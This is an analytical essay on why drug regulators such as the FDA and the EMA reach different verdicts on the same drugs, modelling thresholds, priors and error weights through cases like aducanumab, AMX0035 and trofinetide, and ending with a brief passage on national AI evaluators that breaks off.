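Suppose two agencies both put p at 0.6. One considers the two errors equally bad (A = R), so its threshold is 0.5 and it approves the drug. The other considers a bad approval twice as bad as a bad refusal (A = 2R), so its threshold is 0.67 and it refuses. If R is 1, the more cautious agency expects a loss of 0.8 from approving and 0.6 from refusing. Neither agency has misjudged the drug, and reviewing the trial data together again wouldn't make them agree.

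These two agencies would still agree on most drugs, because they disagree only when p is between 0.5 and 0.67. According to Cancer World's *Approval rating*, most if not all differences over authorising cancer drugs involve drugs with a narrow margin between benefit and harm, which is where the model predicts disagreement.

Agencies with the same threshold can also reach different decisions if they started with different beliefs about whether the drug works. Under Bayes' rule, an agency should update its belief by multiplying its prior odds (the odds that the drug works, before seeing the trial) by the likelihood ratio (how many times likelier the results are if the drug works than if it doesn't). Suppose that ratio is 3 and both agencies have a threshold of 0.5. A sceptical agency with a prior probability of 0.2 has prior odds of 0.25, so its new odds are 0.75, or a probability of 0.43,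 and it refuses the drug. An agency with a prior probability of 0.5 has prior odds of 1, so its new odds are 3, or a probability of 0.75, and it approves.

Two agencies may also disagree about the likelihood ratio because they interpret the same results differently, for instance if they handle missing patient data differently. Or they may be answering different questions, in which case p means something different at each agency.

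| What differs | Agency that approves | Agency that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | p = 0.6, threshold 0.5 | p = 0.6, threshold 0.67 |
| Prior | Prior 0.5, ratio 3, so p = 0.75; threshold 0.5 | Prior 0.2, ratio 3, so p = 0.43; threshold 0.5 |
| Reading | Prior 0.3, ratio 3, so p = 0.56; threshold 0.5 | Prior 0.3, ratio 2, so p = 0.46; threshold 0.5 |
| Question | p is the chance that a surrogate predicts a benefit | p is the chance that patients already benefit enough |

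When agencies differ in their priors or their readings of the evidence, they disagree about facts, and one of them is closer to the truth even if nobody can yet tell which. Agencies can also differ in A and R because they disagree about how bad each error is, and knowing the drug's exact effect would not resolve that disagreement.

The probability p that a drug's benefit is worth its harm also depends on a value judgement, because agencies can value the same benefit differently. Two agencies could be equally certain that a drug slows decline by half a point and causes a serious bleed in one patient per thousand, yet one could put p near 1 and the other near 0. The weights therefore include how much harm a benefit can justify, as well as how bad each error would be.

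The model also assumes that each agency has a single probability and threshold, but an agency's experts differ on both. The CHMP recommends a drug only if most of its voting members think p is above their own thresholds. At the FDA, the view of the official who signs the decision matters most, unless a superior intervenes. So two agencies could reach opposite decisions even if their experts held the same range of views.

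### When a regulator can change its mind

The power to withdraw a drug lowers A, because a mistaken approval does less damage if it doesn't last. Suppose that, if the drug is bad, the agency will remove it with probability q, after a share t of the harm has occurred. The expected loss from a bad approval is then

A × (1 − q + qt).

The legal power to withdraw a drug makes little difference unless the agency is likely to use it. For the cautious agency, A = 2R and p = 0.6. If it is certain to remove a bad drug after a quarter of the harm, the expected loss from approving a bad drug falls from 2R to 0.5R and the threshold for approval falls from 0.67 to 0.33, so it should approve. If there is only a 20 per cent chance that it will remove the drug at that point, the expected loss is still 1.7R and the threshold is 0.63, so it should refuse.

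Demanding another trial helps in the same way, by making the agency more likely to discover its mistake, or to discover it sooner. But a trial due in eight years, like the one the FDA required for aducanumab, leaves time for much of the harm to occur. Refusals can also be temporary, since a company can reapply or request a re-examination, and this lowers R. A regulator that considers the chance to undo an approval but not a refusal will set its threshold too low.

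According to Salcher-Konrad and colleagues, the EMA gave the leukaemia drug ponatinib ordinary approval based on a single-arm trial, which has no comparison group. The FDA saw a possible safety problem in the same trial and, partly for that reason, granted accelerated approval and required a randomised trial. Investigators stopped the randomised trial early because patients on ponatinib had more adverse events. The drug left the American market for a time and returned with a narrower indication. The EMA reviewed the new evidence, which existed only because the FDA had required the trial, and still judged that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks.

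Many required studies are less useful. In the same sample, 41 per cent of the confirmatory trials that followed accelerated approval enrolled different patients from those covered by the label, such as people at an earlier stage of treatment. In five cases the FDA released the company from an obligation and counted the obligation as fulfilled on time. An agency that expects similar results from its own follow-up should lower its estimate of A only a little.

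### How strict should the standard be?

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the trial size and false-positive rate that would minimise the expected loss when testing drugs for 25 leading causes of death in the United States. They assumed that a drug either has a fixed benefit or has only side effects, and that the two are equally likely before the trial. They estimated the loss from side effects at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 1 is death. For the loss from refusing a good drug, they used the severity of the disease, based on the deaths and disability it causes.

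The table gives three of their results. Its third column applies the threshold formula to their estimates of the losses.

| Disease | Severity | Decision threshold | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.2% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 0.28 | 5.1% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.09 | 27.9% |

The usual false-positive rate in such trials is 2.5 per cent, which would be too strict for pancreatic cancer and Alzheimer's and too lenient for prostate cancer. In the final version of the study, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the appropriate rate at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

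These results support accepting more doubt when a disease is severe and has no good treatment. They don't show that the FDA was right about the Alzheimer's drugs, because the Alzheimer's threshold of 0.28 depends heavily on how much patients lose when a regulator refuses a good drug. The model sets this loss at the disease's full severity, but lecanemab slowed decline by only about 27 per cent. Multiplying R by 0.27 to reflect this raises the threshold to 0.59. This adjustment is crude, but Montazerhodjat and Lo mention mild dementia as a condition for which the two losses might be about equal, which gives a threshold of 0.5. Reasonable people could therefore set thresholds far enough apart to disagree about the same drug.

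A prior of 0.5 seems generous for a drug aimed at amyloid, given how many such drugs had failed before aducanumab. A lower prior would require stronger evidence from the trial.

### What regulators say about uncertainty

The best direct evidence that the agencies weigh errors differently comes from interviews. *How do the EMA and FDA decide which anticancer drugs make it* (Tafuri, Stolk and colleagues, 2014) reports 2012 interviews with seven EMA and six FDA regulators, all with long experience of cancer drug decisions. The regulators' main message was that the agencies handle uncertainty differently, and that the FDA is more willing to take risks so that patients get new treatments sooner. They also said that the agencies deal with companies and patients differently and might judge endpoints differently.

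In an interview study with thirteen participants, regulators attributed some disagreements between the agencies to progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse. They said the EMA saw it as a benefit in itself, while the FDA saw it as a surrogate. That could explain why the EMA gave some drugs ordinary approval when the FDA gave only accelerated approval. But regulators may be wrong about what drives their decisions. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues checked seven such cases in their sample and found only one that this difference might explain, and EU law could also explain that one.

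Approval rates for drugs tested in single-arm trials are consistent with the FDA being more tolerant of risk than the EMA. Mahlich, Riou and Verry (2023), in *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation*, cite a study of 44 applications that relied on such trials and went to both agencies between 1999 and 2014. The FDA rejected one and the EMA nine. Mahlich and colleagues hypothesise that the difference comes from a liberal tradition going back to Adam Smith and a paternalist one going back to Hegel. A simpler explanation is that some of the gap may come from the legal routes available rather than from attitudes to risk. In their figures for 2005 to 2017, 56 per cent of the single-arm applications to the FDA ended in accelerated approval, while 24 per cent of those to the EMA ended in conditional authorisation.

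The FDA was the stricter agency in eight of the nine cases between 2014 and 2016 where the two agencies' first decisions differed, which also counts against the idea that it is generally more tolerant of risk. If the FDA weighs benefits and risks differently from the EMA, the difference probably varies by type of disease. There is little research on this. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* reviews earlier studies, ten of which looked mainly at how fast the FDA decided and only five at whether it approved the drug.

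### Many analysts, one dataset

Experts can also disagree about evidence when they have no decision to make. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates, expressed as odds ratios where 1 means no difference, ran from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly triple the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against darker-skinned players and nine did not. No team had to approve or refuse anything, so the consequences of errors can't explain the spread. Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that such variation may be hard to avoid even among honest experts.

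The teams' results may have varied partly because the question was unclear. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a later study of the same kind, reports that sociologists who re-examined the football project found four interpretations of what the teams had been asked, and blamed the varied results on this lack of clarity. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, likewise argue that avoidable pitfalls contributed to the variation in such studies. Analysts may also choose methods out of habit. In the marital status study, the only two analysts who chose one particular regression method worked at the same institute. Agencies train their own statisticians, so whole agencies could differ in this way.

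Fixing the question doesn't remove every difference. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The agents still made different but defensible choices of control variables, regression methods and ways of combining years. Some of this variation arose because the researchers deliberately varied the underlying model and the instructions. AI agents are attractive for such work because they save human labor. According to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), an earlier finance project with 164 human teams took about 27 person-years.

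The football study covers only one question, so it can't show how often analysts disagree. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) had at least five researchers independently reanalyse one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, but 74 per cent reached the original conclusion. Another 24 per cent found no effect or an unclear one, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect. Analysts who disagreed were mostly divided over whether there was an effect at all, a question drug regulators often face too.

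Analysts' expectations may also influence how they read evidence. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a brain-imaging project with 38 separate analyses, in which teams tended to agree less on hypotheses that had weak or inconsistent support in earlier research. This may be because teams trusted results that matched the literature, or because well-supported effects are larger and easier to find.

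Regulators reading a large drug trial probably disagree less than these teams did, because patients are assigned at random and the company specifies its main analysis in advance. They still have to choose which results to rely on. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* gives the example of celecoxib, a painkiller. A prominent publication reported that after six months, patients taking it had less major bleeding than patients taking similar drugs, but regulators who analysed the planned one-year results could not confirm this. The regulators had a good reason to prefer the one-year analysis because it was the planned one, a reason the teams analysing the football data lacked.

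### What differed in the Alzheimer's cases

The FDA and the CHMP reached opposite decisions on aducanumab mainly because the FDA asked whether a benefit could be predicted, while the CHMP asked whether one had been demonstrated. Someone could expect the drug to help and still think, without contradiction, that Biogen had not shown that it does.

Different legal questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because the FDA reviewers Krudys and Massie worked under the same American law and still read the two trials differently. FDA staff probably also had different prior beliefs about amyloid. Someone who already believed the amyloid hypothesis would find it easier to dismiss the ENGAGE trial as bad luck.

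How the FDA weighed the two kinds of error seems to have played a part too. According to Pink Sheet's *Tolerating False Positives*, the agency was concerned about "the cost of committing a Type II error", which here means rejecting a good drug, when it approved aducanumab. This concern may even have influenced which question the agency chose to answer, since officials who greatly feared that error had a reason to look for a legal route on which the evidence was good enough. The records of their late turn to accelerated approval don't show a motive, however.

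Both agencies ended up judging lecanemab's effect on symptoms and accepted that it was real, so they asked much the same question and read the evidence similarly. They differed mainly in the weights they gave to benefit and harm, specifically in how much brain swelling and bleeding (ARIA) a benefit of 0.45 points could justify. Uncertainty about the long-term benefit and about ARIA in ordinary clinics probably widened the gap, because the experts had to rely partly on their priors on those points.

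The CHMP reversed itself after Eisai narrowed the indication, which changed the question the committee had to decide. Its members split 17 to 15, even though they had the same dossier and applied the same legal test. If one member of the majority had given slightly more weight to the bleeding, the EU might have refused the drug, and people might have mistakenly attributed the refusal to a European attitude to risk.

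### Can the model explain anything?

One objection to the model is that it can fit any decision after the fact. This is true of a single verdict, which shows only whether p was above or below the threshold. If an agency approves a drug, one can say that its p was high or its threshold low, and if it refuses, one can say the reverse. For any p between 0 and 1, some ratio of A to R makes approval rational and another makes refusal rational.

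Montazerhodjat and Lo worked backwards from the standard trial, which has a 2.5 per cent false-positive rate and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, and calculated that it would be ideal for a disease with a severity of only 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. Concluding from this that the FDA cares too little about serious diseases requires assuming that the standard trial is the best one for some disease and that the prior probability that a drug works is always 0.5. If the FDA's prior is lower, its strictness may reflect doubt about new drugs rather than indifference to patients.

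The lecanemab case is better supported because both sides of the CHMP published their reasons and used much the same numbers. Published reasons can still be rationalisations, so better evidence would have to be collected before the verdict. Each assessor could write down how likely the drug is to slow decline by a given amount, and the smallest benefit that would justify its known harms. If assessors at two agencies gave the same probabilities and then voted differently, the cause would be how they weigh benefits against harms. Researchers could also give assessors from both agencies identical fictional dossiers and change one feature at a time, such as the severity of the disease or the number of trials.

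The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials could make priors easier to see. *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance treats a prior as information from before the study rather than a subjective belief. A company would then have to state and defend its prior in advance. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) points out that the first approach in the draft calibrates the trial to the false-positive rate. If the FDA keeps a conventional rate, its weights will stay implicit even when the prior is public.

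Patterns across many drugs would also help show whether regulators differ in their prior beliefs or in which mistakes they most want to avoid. A regulator that starts out doubtful that targeting amyloid works should be harder on amyloid drugs than on other Alzheimer's treatments. A regulator that especially fears refusing a good drug for a fatal disease should be lenient whatever the drug's mechanism. BioCentury counted five drugs for neurodegenerative diseases that the FDA approved and the CHMP rejected. If their mechanisms differ, they fit the second pattern somewhat better, but five drugs are too few for a proper test.

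New trials resolve some splits but not others. Suppose another trial produces results ten times likelier if the drug works. The sceptical agency's probability rises from 0.43 to 0.88 and the more hopeful agency's from 0.75 to 0.97, so both approve. The two agencies that split at p = 0.6 because of their thresholds would move to 0.94 and also approve. So when agencies agree after a new trial, we can't tell from this whether they originally split over their priors or over how harmful each kind of error would be. If the agencies already accept the size of the benefit but disagree about what it is worth, confirming that size in another trial won't make them agree.

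It takes many approvals to judge from later failures whether an agency's threshold is too low. An agency with a lower threshold should approve more drugs that turn out not to work. Pink Sheet's *Regulatory Flexibility* reported that the FDA approved AMX0035 for the fatal nerve disease ALS while acknowledging uncertainty it considered acceptable for that disease. The next large trial failed and the company withdrew the drug, according to *Current and emerging therapeutic strategies for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*. But an agency that approves ten drugs, each with a 0.6 probability of working, should expect about four of them not to work, so one failure doesn't show that its threshold was too low.

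## What happened after other split verdicts

AMX0035 is the clearest case of a split decision that a later trial tested. The FDA approved it, despite acknowledged doubts, for ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement and kills most patients within a few years. Few other split decisions have been tested so directly, and the tests that exist mostly concern drugs that one agency approved. Examples of an agency approving too readily are therefore easier to find than examples of one refusing too readily.

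### AMX0035 and the larger trial

Amylyx, an American company, relied mainly on CENTAUR, a 24-week trial in 137 patients. Investigators rated everyday functions such as speaking, eating and breathing on a 48-point scale. *Trial of sodium phenylbutyrate–taurursodiol for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* reports that patients lost an average of 1.24 points a month on the drug and 1.66 on placebo, a difference of about 2.3 points over the trial. According to the abstract on theMednet, the secondary outcomes did not differ significantly, and the investigators concluded that longer and larger trials were necessary.

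After 24 weeks, patients in both groups could take the drug. *Analysis of sodium phenylbutyrate and taurursodiol survival effect in ALS* (Paganoni, Quintana and colleagues, 2023) reported that patients who started on the drug lived a median of 4.8 months longer than those who started on placebo and had a 36 per cent lower risk of death. Because placebo patients had switched to the drug, which made this comparison less clear, the researchers, one of whom worked for Amylyx, also compared treated patients with people from earlier trials who had never taken it.

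Canada approved AMX0035 conditionally in June 2022 and the FDA gave it ordinary approval that September, according to Citeline's *Bad News For Amylyx As EMA Upholds Rejection Of ALS Drug Albrioza*. The CHMP recommended refusal in June 2023 and confirmed this in October. EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Albrioza* (2023) gives two reasons: the CENTAUR trial did not show convincingly that the drug slowed the disease, and the survival data were unreliable because of how Amylyx, the drug's maker, had collected and analysed them. According to Citeline's *Amylyx To Appeal Against EMA Rejection Of ALS Drug Albrioza*, Amylyx said that the same data had supported the American and Canadian approvals.

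The larger trial, PHOENIX, lasted twice as long and had almost five times as many patients. Healio's *Combination ALS therapeutic nonsuperior to placebo in phase 3 clinical trial* (2024) reports that it enrolled 664 patients, 397 of whom received the drug. In March 2024 Amylyx announced that the change in function did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.667). The drug also missed its secondary endpoints, including survival, according to *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, a review of treatments for the disease. Leonard van den Berg, one of the lead investigators, called the trial "well-powered" and "well-executed" in a talk covered by ALS News Today's *AAN 2024* (2024).

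PHOENIX supports the CHMP's doubts about CENTAUR. *Current and emerging therapeutic strategies for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* offers possible explanations for the different results, including PHOENIX's longer placebo period and more geographically varied patients. Researchers looked for these explanations only after learning the result, as Biogen did with ENGAGE. The favourable comparison with patients from earlier trials also looks less persuasive now that PHOENIX, a much larger randomised trial, has found no benefit.

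It is harder to say whether the FDA should have refused. Before the approval, Amylyx publicly promised to withdraw the drug if PHOENIX failed, and it did so in April 2024, about 19 months after the drug was approved. The Hospitalist reported that patients already taking it could move to a free-drug programme. *The Role of SOD1 and Oxidative Stress in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* describes consistent safety in ordinary use, with frequent gut problems and many patients stopping treatment. The approval cost patients and insurers money and probably gave many families false hope, but it doesn't seem to have caused many serious injuries. If the drug had worked, people who could not wait two years for PHOENIX would have benefited. An official who thought at the time that the drug was fairly likely to work could still defend the approval.

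### American approvals that Europe did not follow

Later evidence on Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is more mixed. Boys with this fatal disease lack the muscle protein dystrophin, and the therapy gives them a gene for a shortened version of it. In June 2023 the FDA granted accelerated approval for boys of four and five who could walk, using the amount of shortened protein in muscle as a surrogate for clinical benefit. The placebo-controlled trial EMBARK then followed 125 boys aged four to seven. After a year, the treated boys had improved by 0.65 points more than the placebo group on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that chance could easily explain.

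The head of the FDA's biologics centre nevertheless broadened the approval in June 2024, against agency reviewers' advice. He gave weight to secondary measures, such as how quickly boys could get up from the floor. The broader approval included patients who could no longer walk. In 2025 two teenagers in that group died of acute liver failure after treatment. That July, the CHMP recommended against approving Elevidys because EMBARK had not shown an effect on movement and nobody had established that the shortened protein helped patients. In November the FDA restricted its approval to patients who can walk and added a boxed warning about liver damage.

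The deaths showed that the FDA had gone too far with the broader indication. But the company had asked the EU to authorise Elevidys only for boys aged three to seven who could walk. For those boys, the agencies disagreed about EMBARK and the surrogate, much as they had over aducanumab, and the liver failures among older patients did not resolve that disagreement.

There is even less later evidence on L-glutamine, a treatment for sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder in which misshapen red blood cells block small vessels and cause painful crises. The FDA approved the drug in 2017 because patients taking it in the main trial had fewer hospital visits for crises than those on placebo. According to Brennan, the CHMP concluded in 2019 that the same trial did not show a reduction in crises or hospital visits. About 36 per cent of the patients on glutamine and 24 per cent of those on placebo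 had left the 48-week trial early, so the result depended partly on what analysts assumed about unrecorded crises. No later trial seems to have been large enough to settle whether the drug reduces crises, and years of use can't settle it either, because the number of crises varies widely between patients and from year to year.

The two agencies disagreed over a trial of narsoplimab in only 28 adults. The drug treats an often fatal complication of stem cell transplants in which clots damage organs. According to the FDA, 61 per cent of patients responded, meaning their blood markers improved and they either had better organ function or needed no transfusions. Because the sample was so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 41 to 78 per cent. Everyone in the trial received the drug, so even an exact response rate wouldn't show how many would have improved without it.

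The FDA itself rejected narsoplimab in 2021 because it was concerned about estimating the drug's effect from these data. The company, Omeros, appealed, and the agency recommended comparing the 28 patients' survival with that of more than 100 untreated patients in a registry, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA delays Omeros' 2nd attempt at transplant drug's approval by 3 months*. Omeros reported a large survival benefit. The FDA approved the drug on 23 December 2025, according to its *Drug Trials Snapshots*.

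EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Yartemlea* (2026), which uses the drug's brand name, explains why the CHMP gave a negative opinion on 25 June 2026. The patients had also been taking other medicines, and the investigators had changed the study while it was under way. Published studies of other treatments showed similar results. The committee also thought that the survival comparison could not reliably confirm a benefit. Patients in a registry may be sicker than those in a trial, or may have received different care, and statistical matching corrects only for recorded differences.

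The two dossiers differed. The FDA's announcement cites 19 patients treated outside the trial under an expanded access programme, while the EMA's explanation mentions 43, and Omeros said that its European application included outcomes for more than 130. But the extra patients had no randomised comparison group either, so their outcomes could not resolve the CHMP's main objection.

By early October 2026 the CHMP had re-examined the drug and again recommended refusal. Omeros complained that the committee had not given its outside experts the patient-level data the company submitted in August, even though those experts had recommended that someone review such data. If that account is complete, the complaint is reasonable. But the experts wanted the review to understand which patients responded and survived, and that doesn't mean they had concluded that the drug works. Without a trial that has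 a proper comparison group, it will be hard to tell whether the FDA was right to change its mind or the CHMP was right to refuse.

### European approvals that the FDA did not follow

Lytenava is a form of bevacizumab made for injection into the eye to treat wet macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. Doctors already treat the disease by injecting small doses of bevacizumab repackaged from a cancer drug. In the main trial of 228 patients, more patients had a large improvement in vision on Lytenava than on ranibizumab, an established treatment that was given less often in the trial. The FDA rejected Lytenava in August 2023 because of manufacturing problems and because it wanted stronger evidence that the product worked. The EU authorised it in May 2024.

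Lytenava's maker, Outlook Therapeutics, ran another trial in about 400 patients. The planned comparison at eight weeks did not rule out that Lytenava was worse than ranibizumab by more than an agreed margin. The FDA then rejected the drug twice more in 2025. Pink Sheet's *Three Rejections By The US FDA For Outlook’s Lytenava Despite EU Approval* reported that the agency was still asking for more confirmatory evidence.

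The failed trial gives some support to the FDA's caution, but the EU decided before the results came out, so the agencies' current positions rest on different evidence. Independent trials had also shown that repackaged bevacizumab works about as well as ranibizumab, so it would be surprising if Lytenava did nothing. The FDA objected that Outlook had not shown, to the usual standard, that its own product works. American patients probably lose less from this refusal than from most, because their doctors can still use repackaged bevacizumab.

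Ataluren is a clearer example of a European approval that did not last. It was one of the two drugs on which the agencies still differed at the end of the joint study of 107 applications. The EU authorised it conditionally in 2014 for some patients with Duchenne, the disease that Elevidys treats. The CHMP concluded that later trials had not confirmed the benefit, and in March 2025 the European Commission declined to renew the authorisation. The EU had accepted uncertain evidence for ataluren that the FDA would not accept, and the reverse happened with Elevidys, so it is hard to explain both decisions by saying that one agency is always more cautious about Duchenne.

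### Trofinetide's second verdict

The FDA approved trofinetide in 2023 for Rett syndrome, a rare disorder of brain development that mainly affects girls. The main study compared it with placebo for 12 weeks in 187 girls and women. Caregivers rated symptoms on a questionnaire, and clinicians rated overall improvement. EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Daybu* (2026), which uses trofinetide's brand name, explains the CHMP's negative opinion of 26 February. The committee thought the effects too small to matter to patients. It also objected that the study had not assessed several key symptoms, and that the long-term results were hard to interpret because so many patients had dropped out.

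The company, Acadia, responded by proposing to treat only neurobehavioural symptoms, such as repetitive hand movements, anxiety and problems with sleep and communication, and by raising the minimum age from two to five to match the study. On 25 June the CHMP accepted the drug on these terms. EMA's *Approval of the marketing authorisation for Daybu* (2026) still describes the improvements as small, but adds that they were relevant for such a rare and serious disorder. The European Commission has since authorised the drug, as Lobo reports in *Daybu wins approval in EU as region’s first Rett syndrome treatment*.

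The narrower indication resolved two of the objections, because a drug for behavioural symptoms doesn't have to prevent seizures and the youngest patients were no longer included. The measured effect was no larger, but the committee had changed its view of whether that effect was worth having. It had consulted specialists and parents, as it had the first time, and heard from families whose children had taken the drug. Lecanemab's case was similar, except that its narrower indication also removed much of the harm.

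No new trial had found a larger benefit, and the CHMP never accepted the broader American indication, so the reversal doesn't show that the FDA had been right from the start. Osborne, in *Daybu readthrough in EU?*, reported that Zevra Therapeutics would try to follow Acadia's example after the CHMP found insufficient proof that arimoclomol, its drug for a rare inherited disease, was effective.

### Why mistaken refusals are harder to see

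If an agency approves a useless drug, a later trial may expose the mistake, as PHOENIX did, and if it approves a dangerous one, doctors may report injuries. Refusing a good drug leaves no similar evidence, because the patients who would have benefited get worse or die of their disease. Suppose a refused drug would have cut deaths among 100 patients from 50 to 45. Nobody could identify the five who died because of the refusal, or even know that there were five.

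The company may also stop studying a drug it can't sell, especially if it is small and has only one product. Regulators can require more trials from a company that wants to keep its approval, but have little power over one that has given up. If the company runs another trial and wins approval, people usually describe the first refusal as a delay rather than a mistake, even if patients suffered while they waited.

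This can badly distort the record. Imagine 100 drugs that one agency approved and the other refused, of which 60 are worth having. Suppose later evidence exposes 30 of the 40 bad drugs but clearly confirms only 15 of the 60 good ones. Among the 45 drugs with a known outcome, the approving agency would appear to have been wrong two-thirds of the time, even though it was right on 60 of the 100. Any real tally of later failures will be biased in the same direction if bad approvals are easier to detect than bad refusals.

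Choosing only split decisions creates another bias, because it leaves out cases in which both agencies were wrong. The CHMP and the FDA had both approved Tavneos, a drug for rare inflammations of the blood vessels. *On second try, Acadia drug gets nod from European regulators* (Gardner, 2026) reported that the CHMP had recommended revoking its authorisation at the same June meeting where it accepted trofinetide. New information had raised doubts about the integrity of the data from the main study, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV (2026). Fierce Pharma's *Europe's CHMP reverses endorsement of Tavneos as Amgen FDA hearing looms* noted that an FDA hearing on the drug was still to come. If the data prove unreliable, both regulators will have approved the drug on the same faulty evidence, and their agreement will have given doctors more confidence in it than it deserved. A disagreement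 in 2021 might have led someone to check the data sooner.

### Following every split

A fair comparison would take every split in a given period and find out whether each drug worked and what harm it did. No study seems to have done this. Kashoki and colleagues came closest in one respect, by following all nine of the first-decision splits in their sample to a final decision. In seven, the agency that had at first held back later approved the drug. This doesn't show that the first agency to approve was right in those seven cases, because the agencies will tend to converge on approval whichever of them judged better at first. Companies can keep sending a reluctant regulator more data, while an agency that has approved a drug seldom reopens the question without new evidence against it.

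*New drug submissions in Canada* (Lexchin, 2023) covers every new active substance that Health Canada, the national regulator, decided on or that a company withdrew between December 2015 and the end of 2022. Health Canada approved 257 of the 272. In most of the other 15 cases, the company withdrew its submission after Health Canada found problems with the data. One of these drugs, finerenone, succeeded on a second attempt. The FDA had approved seven of the 15 and the EMA six. The FDA and Health Canada had considered similar information on at least four of the seven, so Lexchin concluded that differences in data, timing and indication did not fully explain the different outcomes and that regulatory culture may have played a part.

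Three of the seven drugs later left the American market. The weight-loss drug lorcaserin left 32 months after its maker gave up in Canada, and the cancer drug panobinostat left almost six years after its maker did. Lexchin attributed both removals to safety, although panobinostat's owner gave up the drug's approval because it couldn't complete the trials the FDA required. Aducanumab left in 2024.

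Three departures out of seven don't necessarily show that Health Canada was right, because it published few details of its objections. The main problem with lorcaserin was a possible increase in cancer, later found in a trial of about 12,000 people. Health Canada had only "open questions about the data", so it may have kept the drug out for some other reason. Lexchin also looked only at drugs that failed in Canada. A full assessment would include drugs that Health Canada approved and another agency refused, some of which may have done badly too.

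### One drug, two markets

A company with a split verdict usually sells the drug where it can and keeps trying elsewhere. Omeros earned $28.5 million from narsoplimab in the United States in the second quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Omeros Faces Second Rejection Of Narsoplimab In Europe* (2026). For years, European doctors could request the unapproved drug for individual patients through the company's compassionate-use programme. Omeros has told the CHMP that it intends to end that programme because American demand is using up the supply, though patients already on the drug will receive enough to finish their treatment. The company hopes to offer paid access for named patients instead, in countries that allow this. So approval in one market can make a drug harder to obtain in another, at least for a time.

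Some patients travel instead. This is more practical for a gene therapy given once than for an antibody infused every two weeks, with brain scans in between. Families from several European countries have raised money to have their sons treated abroad with Elevidys, which has an American list price of $3.2 million. The boys' doctors at home must then watch for liver damage from a treatment they may never have used. Travel also makes it harder to compare outcomes between the two markets, because the families who can raise the money are not typical.

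A split verdict can help by keeping a good placebo-controlled trial possible. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to accept a one-in-two or one-in-three chance of placebo. Investigators can still recruit patients in a country where the drug isn't on sale, and the results help patients in both places.

### When a third country relies on the verdict

Smaller countries can't repeat every review, and many use the work of a larger agency. The UK has done this more formally since January 2024 through its International Recognition Procedure. A company with approval from one of several trusted regulators, including the FDA and the EMA, can ask the British regulator to rely on that assessment. The British regulator aims to decide straightforward applications within 60 days and others within 110, and it can still refuse. The UK authorised Lytenava through this procedure in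 July 2024, soon after the EU had done so and after the FDA had rejected it once.

Reliance saves months of waiting and specialist work that a small agency may not have the staff to do. Any specialists it does have can instead assess drugs that nobody else has assessed, or monitor safety. Reliance may also lead to better decisions if the trusted agency has more expertise or better access to the data.

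Reliance does, however, mean that countries make the same mistakes together. Suppose any agency has a 10 per cent chance of approving a given bad drug. If five countries review it independently, the chance that all five approve it is one in 100,000. If four of them follow the fifth, that chance is 10 per cent. The expected number of mistaken approvals is 0.5 in both cases, but reliance removes the independent refusals that might have alerted the countries that approved the drug.

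The rule for choosing which agency to follow also matters. Suppose the FDA and the EMA each approve 10 per cent of bad drugs and refuse 10 per cent of good ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule in the third country | Bad drug gets in | Good drug stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the same agency | 10% | 10% |
| Accept a drug that either agency approved | 19% | 1% |
| Accept only a drug that both approved | 1% | 19% |

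A country that recognises approvals from several regulators is close to the second row, because companies will present whichever approval they have. Real agencies often read the same trials, so their mistakes are not independent and the true differences between the rows are smaller. But for a drug with a split verdict, the choice of rule decides the outcome. A regulator can reduce the risk without a full review by asking why the other agency refused the drug and examining only that point.

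## How evaluators can test one AI model and get different results

When the FDA and the CHMP disagreed about a drug, they had usually reviewed the same trials, because the company had run them and sent both the results. National AI evaluators mostly produce their own data. Each gets access to a model, chooses tasks, runs the model on them and scores its answers. Two evaluators can therefore report different scores for the same model before either has decided whether it is dangerous.

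But AI tests are much easier to repeat than drug trials. After EMERGE and ENGAGE gave conflicting results for aducanumab, only another trial lasting years could have settled the matter. An AI evaluator can often rerun a test in days and compare its logs with someone else's.

### What the public evaluators test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its best-known public evaluations are of Chinese models. In an early one, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption, and also looked at censorship. In 2026 it tested a newer DeepSeek model on cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI also drafts guidance on running tests and has agreed to help evaluate models that federal agencies are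 considering buying, according to NIST.

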